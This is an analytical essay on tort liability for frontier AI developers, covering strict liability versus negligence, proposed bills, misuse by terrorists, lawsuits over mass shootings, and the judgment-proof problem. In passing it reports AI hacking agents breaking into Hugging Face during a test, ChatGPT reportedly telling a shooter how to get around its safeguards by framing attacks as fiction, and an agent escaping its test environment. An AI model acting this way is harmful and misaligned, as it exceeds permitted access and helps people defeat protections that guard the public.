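In the early-release example, suppose hospitals and researchers would gain $100 million from having the model six months sooner, none of which the developer could collect. Society would gain $130 million from the release, including the developer's $30 million, and expect to lose $50 million. The release is worthwhile, but a strictly liable developer still compares only its own $30 million with the $50 million and waits. Under negligence, a jury could count the $100 million and find the release reasonable.

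Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly on this ground, and thinks general-purpose models are especially likely to have such benefits. Strict liability could also make developers avoid the consumer market, where some users are mentally ill, and sell to businesses instead. It could discourage them from offering tools that help doctors diagnose illness, because a plausible but mistaken suggestion would sometimes contribute to a death. An older answer, from an 1880 English case, is that if a dangerous machine cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does, its owner should stop using it. Ramakrishnan replies that real markets also drive out things worth keeping, and that liability has probably driven out some vaccines.

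Weil would rather have governments subsidise the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He argues that letting developers avoid paying for the risks they create is a poorly targeted subsidy, and Congress already spends billions on better ones. In the example, a subsidy of $100 million would make the early release profitable even under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan answers that developers also decide how a model should respond to each kind of request. If a user asks for code that has both harmless and harmful uses, a strictly liable developer has reason to make the model refuse, however large its general subsidy for AI development. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would change that decision, and no legislature is likely to create one soon. Paying the subsidy after each lawsuit would be simpler, but it would amount to a government compensation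 scheme that needlessly requires a trial.

His argument is the more persuasive one for everyday harms, but his objection is much weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes. Most of his examples of suppressed benefits involve one victim, such as a patient with a wrong diagnosis. A developer that is strictly liable only for mass deaths has no new reason to withhold medical advice. The objection still holds for a model that finds software flaws, because the developer would have a new reason to withhold it.

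### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommended strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a presumption of negligence for those one tier below. On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack, the institute published a full model bill limited to catastrophes. The bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would have state legislatures declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so courts would no longer need to weigh the Restatement factors.

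The ARCH Act, as the bill is called for short, would apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of causing catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

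The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims should not have to prove carelessness or a defect, because developers keep the evidence private.

Deaths and injuries would count whether they came from one event or from all of a developer's models over twelve months. On a plain reading, 100 separate suicides linked to one company's chatbots in a year would qualify as a catastrophe. A family's right to strict liability would then depend on how many other families had suffered a similar loss, and Ramakrishnan's worry about overcautious chatbots would apply again. The yearly count covers far more than the bioweapons and crippled infrastructure that the Institute uses to justify the bill.

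#### Who would pay

Every frontier developer in the "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. The chain could include the company that trained the base model, another that fine-tuned it and a third that published the weights. The developer that paid could then recover a share from each of the others according to its causal contribution.

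The bill exempts deployers, cloud providers, end users, universities and other companies that build on the model, unless a frontier developer controls them. If Ramakrishnan's university carelessly fine-tuned a model and 100 patients died, the bill would make the original developer pay rather than the university, though victims could still sue the university for negligence.

The bill also voids any contract clause that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer, meaning to cover its liability under the act. The bill's findings describe companies that use contracts to shift liability to customers who have little ability to test the model. Read literally, the ban would also void a developer's liability insurance, because an insurer agrees to cover the developer's liability. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, but a legislature that adopted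 the bill should add an exception for insurance.

#### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by the model or its derivatives. This answers the objection that sellers are usually exempt from strict liability. But victims may still be unable to show which model an attacker used, because nobody logs the use of copies running on other people's computers, as a developer can when it runs the model itself.

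Publishing a model's weights makes causation harder to prove, which gives developers a reason to choose this riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would make this problem worse. Under negligence, a developer must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless, a risk it would not face under strict liability alone. The ARCH Act does not address this problem, but it preserves negligence claims, so a careless release would still carry some extra risk for the developer.

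#### The act and the July 2026 incident

The act would not have helped Hugging Face, whose known losses fell far short of the thresholds. The company could argue that it is critical infrastructure, but the bill borrows the federal definition, which covers systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country's security, economy or public health. The agents broke into Hugging Face without shutting it down. If they had disrupted a power grid instead, OpenAI would have been strictly liable whether or not its staff had missed warnings in May.

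Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that courts could apply the existing doctrine to the incident, which he calls a perfect example. Some of the usual objections do not apply. The exemption for sellers would not protect OpenAI, because it was running the agents itself, and few organisations test hundreds of hacking agents with reduced safeguards. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss.

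The incident is also weak evidence of a risk that care cannot eliminate, because a company that acted on the May warnings might have prevented the break-in. This makes the incident a better argument for negligence than for strict liability.

### Rhode Island's bills

Rhode Island legislators proposed a different kind of strict liability in 2025, in Senate bill S 358 and its House companion, H 5224. The bills set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. According to BillTrack50 (2025), they cover injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model's conduct would have been negligent or criminal had a human done the same. Like the ARCH Act, they apply only to models above set computing thresholds.

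Many crimes and some torts depend on a person's state of mind, so the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would bar developers from arguing that an AI system cannot have one. A developer would escape liability if it proved that its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or if the injury came from a "capabilities failure", which seems to mean that the model was not good enough at its task.

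The Rhode Island bills resemble Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care in comparing the model's conduct with a human's. But he would require proof that the developer was careless, whereas the bills would hold even a careful developer liable if its model behaved badly enough. The bills would not cover harm that a user caused intentionally or carelessly, so they would not compensate the victims of a terrorist who used a model to build a weapon. Senator Victoria Gu, the Senate sponsor, told What's Up Newp (2025) that the legislation "narrowly focuses on accidental harms".

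These bills would fit the July 2026 incident much better than the ARCH Act would, provided that Hugging Face could show a link to Rhode Island and a kind of loss that the bills cover. Hugging Face was not a user, and a human who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. Read literally, the exception for careless users could excuse OpenAI because of its own carelessness, since OpenAI was both the developer and the user. A court would probably reject that reading, but the wording suggests that the drafters were thinking of released models, not internal tests.

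Weil endorsed the legislation, calling it "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in a Rhode Island General Assembly press release. On 11 February 2025, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which represents 6,280 businesses, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee to oppose it. The committee recommended holding the House bill for further study that day (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and the Senate bill received the same recommendation on 18 March (Open States, 2025). In Rhode Island this is a common way to shelve a bill without voting it down, and the 2025 proposals went no further. Another House bill with the same purpose was introduced on 27 February 2026 (LegiPlex, *Rhode Island House Bill H8052*, 2026).

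An Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. It would limit developers' liability for critical harms, which it defines to include 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

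## Developer liability when someone misuses a model to kill many people

Terrorists who used a model to kill many people would probably be unable to pay damages, so the victims' families would have to sue the model's developer. The developer would argue that the terrorists' crime, not anything the company did, caused the deaths.

Suppose a small group with no scientific training subscribes to a chatbot and, after months of help from it, starts an outbreak that kills 3,000 people. The developer's testers had reported that users could easily get around the safeguards against biological misuse, but the company released the model anyway. The victims' families sue the developer for negligence.

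### Whether the developer owed the victims any care

In general, the law doesn't require anyone to stop one stranger from hurting another. Under the Third Restatement, this rule applies only to people who did nothing to create the danger. Section 19 adds that conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's wrongdoing. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of a man who hands his car keys to a friend he knows is drunk. Victims' families would argue that the developer similarly created a danger by giving strangers a tool that could help them kill.

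Goldberg and Zipursky warn judges, however, that the Third Restatement overstates existing law. They argue that, taken literally, it would let a crash victim sue someone who had co-signed a car loan for a friend prone to road rage. Illinois's supreme court rejected a similar claim in 1995. In 1999 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the owner of the World Trade Center against a fertiliser manufacturer over the 1993 bombing there. The court held that the company owed no duty and that its conduct was too remote a cause.

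Sellers of cars and guns get similar protection. Ramakrishnan quotes the Third Restatement's commentary, which treats both trades as socially accepted and advises judges to consider public policy before letting a jury decide whether a shop should have screened its customers. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, the 2005 federal statute that shields the gun industry, still allows claims for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows or should know is likely to misuse it. The act covers only firearms and ammunition, so an AI developer would have to win the same protection from a judge or legislators.

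Florida's supreme court was less forgiving of the defendants in a case about a fatal anthrax attack. Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Florida, died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax that someone had mailed there. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that poor security had let someone take the anthrax from a laboratory. Both replied that they had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens*, Anstead (2008) explained that they did have a duty, because they had chosen to work with an extremely dangerous substance and its potential victims had virtually no way to protect themselves. The court quoted the principle from an earlier case that "as the risk grows greater, so does the duty."

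That ruling only allowed the suit to continue. The government later settled for $2.5 million without admitting fault, according to PBS's *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million*.

A judge in the outbreak case would have to decide whether the model was more like fertiliser or anthrax. The developer could argue that, unlike an anthrax laboratory, it has millions of customers with harmless purposes. But a judge would find it hard to treat selling the model as ordinary commerce when the developer's own tests had shown that it could help terrorists. Fertiliser companies do not usually test their products for this and then sell them despite bad results.

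### When a crime cuts off liability

A careless defendant can escape liability if someone else's crime counts as a "superseding" cause. Under Section 34 of the Third Restatement, however, the defendant remains liable for harms whose risk made its conduct careless, even if a criminal inflicted them. Judges once tended to treat the last wrongdoer as the only legal cause of an injury, an approach Section 34 rejects.

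Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate the limit with a badly made car that stalls on a railway crossing. The train driver has time to stop but deliberately hits the car out of malice. The carmaker is not liable for the death, because protecting people from murderous train drivers is not among the reasons for building cars that don't stall. In the outbreak case, by contrast, the safeguards were meant to keep people from using the model to spread disease.

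The older Second Restatement leads to much the same result, according to teaching notes on Open Casebook. California's jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense*, treats the criminal's act as a defence, so the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen this type of crime. That would be difficult because, as Ramakrishnan notes, leading developers promised the White House in 2023 to test whether their models could make weapons easier to develop or acquire.

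The developer's better argument is that almost any crime is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. Everyone knows that some users are violent, but the company may have had no reason to expect that this group could carry out a biological attack. The testers' report weakens this argument because it described the same kind of misuse.

It also matters whether a judge or a jury decides these questions. Goldberg and Zipursky explain that the drafters of the Third Restatement thought judges were dismissing too many cases, so they wanted to leave the questions to jurors. If a judge lets the outbreak case reach a jury, the developer will probably offer far more to settle. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, so that the fear of trials doesn't keep useful models off the market.

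The jury would also divide the blame. Suppose the losses come to $10 billion and the jury assigns 80% of the fault to the terrorists and 20% to the developer. In some states the developer would owe only $2 billion, and the families would never recover the rest. In others, the families could collect the full $10 billion from the developer.

### Whether the model made a difference

The victims' families would have to prove that the attack would have failed without the model's help, and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented the model from giving that help. If the model only summarised a textbook that the attackers already owned, the developer would not be liable, however poor its safeguards were.

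The best evidence would come from the group itself. Notebooks, messages or a surviving member might show that the plan had stalled until the chatbot found the mistake. The developer's logs would show what the group asked and what the model answered, and experts could testify about how easily a beginner could have found the same help elsewhere.

Lawyers on both sides would also cite experiments. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The developer would tell the jury that if these models did not help novices in a laboratory, its own model probably did not help the terrorists.

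The trial would be weak evidence about a model released in late 2026, because models have improved a great deal since then. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that the models made no difference, because a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. The terrorists may also have been more determined or had more time than the volunteers.

Even a trial of the right model would establish causation only if the effect was large. Suppose 2% of comparable groups succeed without the model and 5% succeed with it. About two of every five groups that succeed with the model would have succeeded anyway, so there is a 60% chance that any one successful group needed it, which meets the "more likely than not" standard. If the model raises the success rate only from 2% to 3%, the chance is one in three, and the families lose unless they have other evidence.

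In general, plaintiffs can prove causation with statistics alone only if the model more than doubled the attackers' chance of success. Some American courts apply the same test in suits over toxic chemicals. This test would weaken deterrence, because the developer of a model that made successful attacks 50% more common might never have to pay anything.

Ramakrishnan's examples of courts easing the burden of proof include *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Nobody saw how they drowned, partly because there was no lifeguard, so California's supreme court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. Families of people killed through the misuse of a model could make a similar argument against a developer that should have monitored its users but kept no records.

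### Hosted models, open weights, fine-tuning and theft

A developer that hosts its own model also has more ways to be careless, because it keeps control over the model. If its staff learned that a particular user was planning an attack and let him keep using the model, the claim would resemble negligent entrustment. The Florida court in the anthrax case cited a similar case, *Suchomajcz v. Hummel Chemical Company* (1975), in which a federal appeals court held that a chemical supplier could be liable to injured children because it allegedly knew that its customer was making illegal firecracker kits. The fertiliser manufacturer had no such knowledge about the bombers.

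With an open-weight release, the developer never deals with the terrorists, so the families have to argue that publishing the weights was itself careless. They could point to safer options, such as giving vetted users access before, or instead of, the general public. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with powerful models. The developer would answer that publication helps independent researchers and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

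As under the ARCH Act's rule for published weights, the families may also be unable to identify which model the terrorists used, leaving several possible defendants. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken sue its manufacturers without knowing which company had made the pills, with each company paying according to its market share. That was fair partly because the pills were interchangeable, whereas models differ in what they can do, and a free download has no obvious market share. Even if the families identify the model, its developer can argue that the terrorists would otherwise have downloaded a competitor's.

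Fine-tuning can put another person between the developer and the terrorists. Suppose a hobbyist strips out a published model's safeguards and posts the modified version, which the terrorists use. The original developer could hardly call this unforeseeable, because people routinely remove safeguards. It would have a much better defence if the hobbyist had given the model a new dangerous ability by training it on specialist data. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's supreme court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for dangers in the finished product, partly because it doubted that a company could insure against every product that might contain its parts. SB 1047 would have gone further than that ruling by extending the original developer's duties to many modified copies.

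If the terrorists used stolen weights, the families would sue over the developer's security rather than its safeguards. The anthrax ruling would help them establish a duty, but theft can break the chain of causation. In a case about teenagers who stole a taxi, the Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) held that a third party's criminally reckless conduct can still be a superseding cause. The families would reply that someone who steals a frontier model, unlike someone who steals a taxi for a ride, may well want its most dangerous abilities.

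Plaintiffs would still have to show that reasonable security would have stopped the theft. This should be easier if an employee walked out with the weights than if a foreign intelligence service broke in. Developers may also be vulnerable when they move weights between sites. Ramakrishnan describes how OpenAI representatives took a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. He argues that negligence law would cover the resulting deaths if a developer skipped such precautions and an enemy intercepted the weights.

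### The suits over mass shootings

Plaintiffs in American courts are already blaming a chatbot for helping a killer. After a gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, victims and their families sued OpenAI in federal court. One survivor's suit also names more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida has brought its own case, which cites the shooting among other harms (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*).

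OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of the private suits. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow has responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The free speech question could matter in the outbreak case too, since a chatbot's help to terrorists would also consist mostly of words.

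OpenAI would have more trouble denying that it knew of any danger in the Tumbler Ridge case. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the small British Columbia town. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

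Survivors, families and the British Columbia government have sued OpenAI in California for negligence. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims before the province sued. The province says that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). To prove causation, it will have to show what the police would have done if OpenAI had called them eight months before the attack.

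In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argues that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Neither the California nor the Florida court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI can be liable.

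On 3 December, however, the California judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The public should be able to read them from 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives. *Mother Jones* has already reported that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If the conversations confirm this, the plaintiffs will have strong evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

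People commit mass shootings without any help from AI, so OpenAI can plausibly say that the killers in these cases did not need ChatGPT. The plaintiffs therefore rely heavily on claims that ChatGPT encouraged the killers and that OpenAI failed to report them. By contrast, untrained terrorists who start an epidemic are much more likely to have needed expert help.

### Whether only applications should bear liability

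Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, thinks developers of general-purpose models should not be liable for misuse. In a June 2024 post cited by Ramakrishnan, he argued that liability should attach only to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for bombs built with their motors, he argued, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful.

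Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". But he agrees with its proponents that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot foresee or insure against all of them, and he accepts that courts may need to narrow the duty of care in many situations.

Ng's rule would make little difference to the outbreak case as first described, because the developer also ran the chatbot, which is an application. The rule would matter most for models with open weights. If the terrorists downloaded such a model and used it directly, no one else would have built an application, so the families could sue only the terrorists.

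Weil distinguishes AI from guns because an AI developer can build in safeguards against misuse, and the motor comparison also fails for this reason. The developer can test whether its model gives useful help with biological weapons, and keep the weights private if the safeguards are too easy to remove. Ng's objection is stronger against liability for the many ordinary crimes that a capable assistant might make slightly easier.

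## Whether liability deters harms too large to pay for

If the families in the outbreak case won a judgment for their full $10 billion in losses, a developer with $5 billion in assets could pay only half. Its executives would know this before the attack, so the unpayable $5 billion would give them no extra reason to prevent it. Economists call a developer judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe.

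In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how being unable to pay for all the harm one causes affects safety. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, which could do billions of dollars of damage. Because the utility can lose only its $100 million, it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely.

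### The care a judgment-proof developer takes

Suppose a developer has assets A, and a disaster involving its model would do harm H. The developer spends x on safety, and the chance of a disaster, p(x), falls as x rises. Society does best if the developer minimises the cost of safety plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × H

A strictly liable developer cannot lose more than A. According to Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, it therefore minimises

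x + p(x) × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. If A is at least as large as H, the developer spends the right amount. If A is smaller, the developer treats the harm as if it were A and stops spending too soon. With A at $5 billion and H at $200 billion, it stops at a point where another dollar of safety would still prevent about $40 of expected harm.

Once the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets, making the harm even larger does not change the developer's choice. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer picks the second, since either disaster would bankrupt it.

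### Three safety programmes

The three safety programmes used earlier to illustrate negligence come from Ramakrishnan's discussion of this problem. The harm is $200 billion, the developer has $5 billion, and the risk without safeguards is 2%. The table adds the cost of each programme to the expected harm or to the developer's expected liability, in millions of dollars. It assumes that courts always enforce the standard they set, and that spending on safety does not reduce what the developer can pay in damages.

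| Programme | Price | Remaining risk | Cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence (courts require advanced) | Developer's cost, negligence (courts require comprehensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

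The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Negligence produces a better result if courts require the advanced programme, because the developer then escapes liability altogether by spending $50 million, whereas under strict liability the same spending only makes liability less likely. For this reason, Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence.

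If courts require the comprehensive programme, however, the developer goes back to the basic one, because complying would cost it $200 million and falling short costs it only $60 million. Even with no safeguards, its expected loss is only $100 million, so no liability rule could make the comprehensive programme worth buying. Courts would get more safety from this developer by setting a lower standard, but tying the standard to what each defendant can afford to lose would reward companies for keeping few assets.

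On these figures, a strictly liable developer chooses the advanced programme only if it has more than $8 billion in assets, and the comprehensive one only if it has more than $37.5 billion. Under negligence, the thresholds are $4 billion and $30 billion, if courts require the programme. Negligence therefore has an advantage only for developers with between $4 billion and $8 billion, or between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives his developer, which has $5 billion, a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes, but on these figures it does so only for the advanced one.

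### When the verdict is uncertain

No developer can be sure what a jury will think of its precautions. If a jury were certain to find the basic programme careless, the developer would choose the advanced programme only if it had more than a 60% chance of clearing the company. If the basic programme had even a 10% chance of clearing the company, the advanced one would need a chance above 80%. Once the basic programme's chance reached 20%, the developer would have no reason to upgrade. After a disaster that killed thousands, jurors might be unwilling to clear anyone, and negligence would then work much like strict liability.

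Ramakrishnan argues that when a company could lose everything, even a modestly better chance of escaping liability is worth a lot. How much it is worth depends on how much the company has to lose. At a 1% risk of disaster, raising the chance of a favourable verdict by ten percentage points is worth $900 million to a developer with $900 billion, but $5 million to one with $5 billion.

He also considers who argues for safety inside a company. Under negligence, the general counsel can tell executives that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection against ruin. Under strict liability, the general counsel loses that argument, and businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about the risk, make more of the decisions. This may matter more than the arithmetic, because executives have no reliable figures for it.

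### Where the threat of a lawsuit fails

The formula assumes that a court will collect whatever the developer has. Weil points out that a catastrophe could stop the legal system from working. In the worst cases, there might be no plaintiffs either. A developer whose model wrecked the economy would lose its assets whether or not anybody sued, so the threat of liability would give it no further reason to take care.

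Liability's deterrent effect also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. The companies that release models most eagerly may be those that most underestimate the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. If the executives in the example believed that every risk was a tenth of its true size, they would expect to lose only $10 million without safeguards, so they would not buy even the basic programme under either rule.

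Competition weakens deterrence further. If one company skimps on safety to release its model first, the others lose customers by waiting, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect irresponsible practices to spread as a result. A developer that is losing the race and running out of money also has fewer assets for a court to take. Weil acknowledges that liability may not fully solve the problem of racing, and suggests that antitrust exemptions and international coordination could help slow the race.

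Regulation avoids some of these problems because it can require a precaution regardless of what the company thinks of the risk or how much money it has. Criminal law can also deter people who have no money left to pay damages. Shavell notes that the fear of prison may make people take care when the threat of losing their assets would not, though criminal penalties are costly to society.

### The incentive not to investigate risks

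Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason not to test their models. Test results may help a plaintiff prove causation, or show that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. A diligent company can cite its testing as proof of reasonable care, but a jury may not agree.

Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test their products or report hazards. Frontier developers face far fewer such requirements. California's SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to skip a test it promised in its published framework, but no harder to leave the test out of the framework.

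The Hugging Face incident shows why a company might hesitate to disclose. OpenAI itself revealed the May warning signs that would now help a plaintiff prove breach, so a lawyer could reasonably advise another developer to say less.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that legislatures could replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Plaintiffs would then no longer have to prove carelessness, so a developer would risk less by writing a memo that proves it. They also proposed requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or counting such work as evidence of care.

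Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that proposal, has since argued that strict liability would at most partly solve the problem and might make it worse. Evidence that a company behaved badly would still expose it to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A strictly liable developer also can no longer defend itself by showing that it took care, so it has more to gain from a lack of evidence about causation.

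Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the developer releases its model. If it hosts the model, it gains less from avoiding tests, because victims may be able to prove causation from its logs anyway. It also has a reason to look for flaws, because it will pay for the harm whether or not it knew about them. A developer that releases open weights gains more from limiting the evidence, since victims may never identify the model. In either case, a developer that expects a disaster to bankrupt it saves little by finding the flaw that would cause it.

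### Smaller harms and reputation

A model that could cause a catastrophe will probably cause smaller harms too, and developers can pay for those. If the same flaw produces both, liability for the smaller ones gives developers a reason to fix it. Weil would strengthen this incentive with punitive damages for near misses. But he concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do much less to prevent catastrophes. A filter that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide, for example, will not keep an agent inside its test environment.

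Ramakrishnan cites several studies that found that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in court. Negligence suits may do more of this damage, because plaintiffs must look for evidence of what the company did wrong. He points to research on car recalls in which private lawsuits helped uncover dangerous defects.

Concern for reputation adds the least deterrence where the judgment-proof problem is worst. Lost customers and a lower share price reduce the value of the same company that a large judgment would bankrupt, so its owners still cannot lose more than they have invested. Executives may care about their own reputations after the company is gone, but it is hard to rely on that concern to deter someone who believes the model is safe.

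### Compulsory insurance and Texas oil drillers

Another reply is to put someone else's money at stake, such as an insurer's. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never otherwise bear.

Suppose a law required Ramakrishnan's developer to carry $50 billion of insurance, and an insurer charged exactly the expected cost of claims. The premium would be $500 million with the basic programme, $250 million with the advanced one and $50 million with the comprehensive one. The comprehensive programme would then be the cheapest choice, even though the insurance would cover only a quarter of the possible harm.

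Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. If it can't, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the developer has less reason to take care than if it were uninsured. Shavell found that it may then be better to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. That rule, however, shuts out companies that could pay for the expected harm of their activity but not for the worst outcome.

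The best evidence on compulsory insurance comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage that exceeded what they could pay. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared small drillers with large ones before and after the change. If small drillers had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage, the rule should have affected them most.

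According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. The drop came partly from drillers closing or producing less. Those with the worst environmental records left the market, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

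This is strong evidence that a company's assets affect how it behaves, but weaker evidence that insurance would work for frontier AI. Texas insurers could base a premium on a driller's safety history, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that uncertainty and the scale of the possible losses may make some of these risks uninsurable.

### Parent companies, lenders and pollution

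A legislature could also make a developer's parent company or investors liable for what the developer cannot pay. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the parent or investors have assets of their own and can control the developer. It could matter for frontier AI because several developers work closely with much larger cloud companies, and because a large company could move its riskiest research into a subsidiary with few assets.

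Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happens when parent companies gain protection from liability for their subsidiaries' environmental cleanup costs. Before the US Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods*, some federal appeals courts made a parent pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court limited this to parents that had directly operated the site. The ruling therefore changed the law in some parts of the country but not where courts already used a narrow test.

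In the five years after the ruling, plants in places where parents gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to other plants. Akey and Appel made comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, which rules out many other explanations. The plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, though they did not produce more. These effects were concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

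The changes are modest and concern pollution that happens every year, which a company can estimate far better than the chance of a catastrophe. Other research on pollution liability is mixed. Akey and Appel cite studies that linked strict liability to fewer environmental accidents, but also one finding that companies can understand their liability for pollution without necessarily being deterred.

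Lenders also seem to respond to liability. A 2008 court ruling against Apex Oil made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that borrowing became more expensive for companies that released the affected chemicals and were close to bankruptcy, and that these companies then polluted less. Toxic releases fell by 19.48% among heavy polluters near bankruptcy. Laura Starks, who discussed the study at a conference, doubted the size of this effect because the ruling coincided with a recession and came shortly before a federal push for stricter enforcement.

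Companies may also become less careful as they run out of money. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American companies that went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, their rate of releasing water pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50%, then returned to its earlier level once they had filed. They may have had little left to lose, or they may have been unable to afford repairs. Either explanation is a reason to worry about an AI developer that is falling behind in an expensive race.

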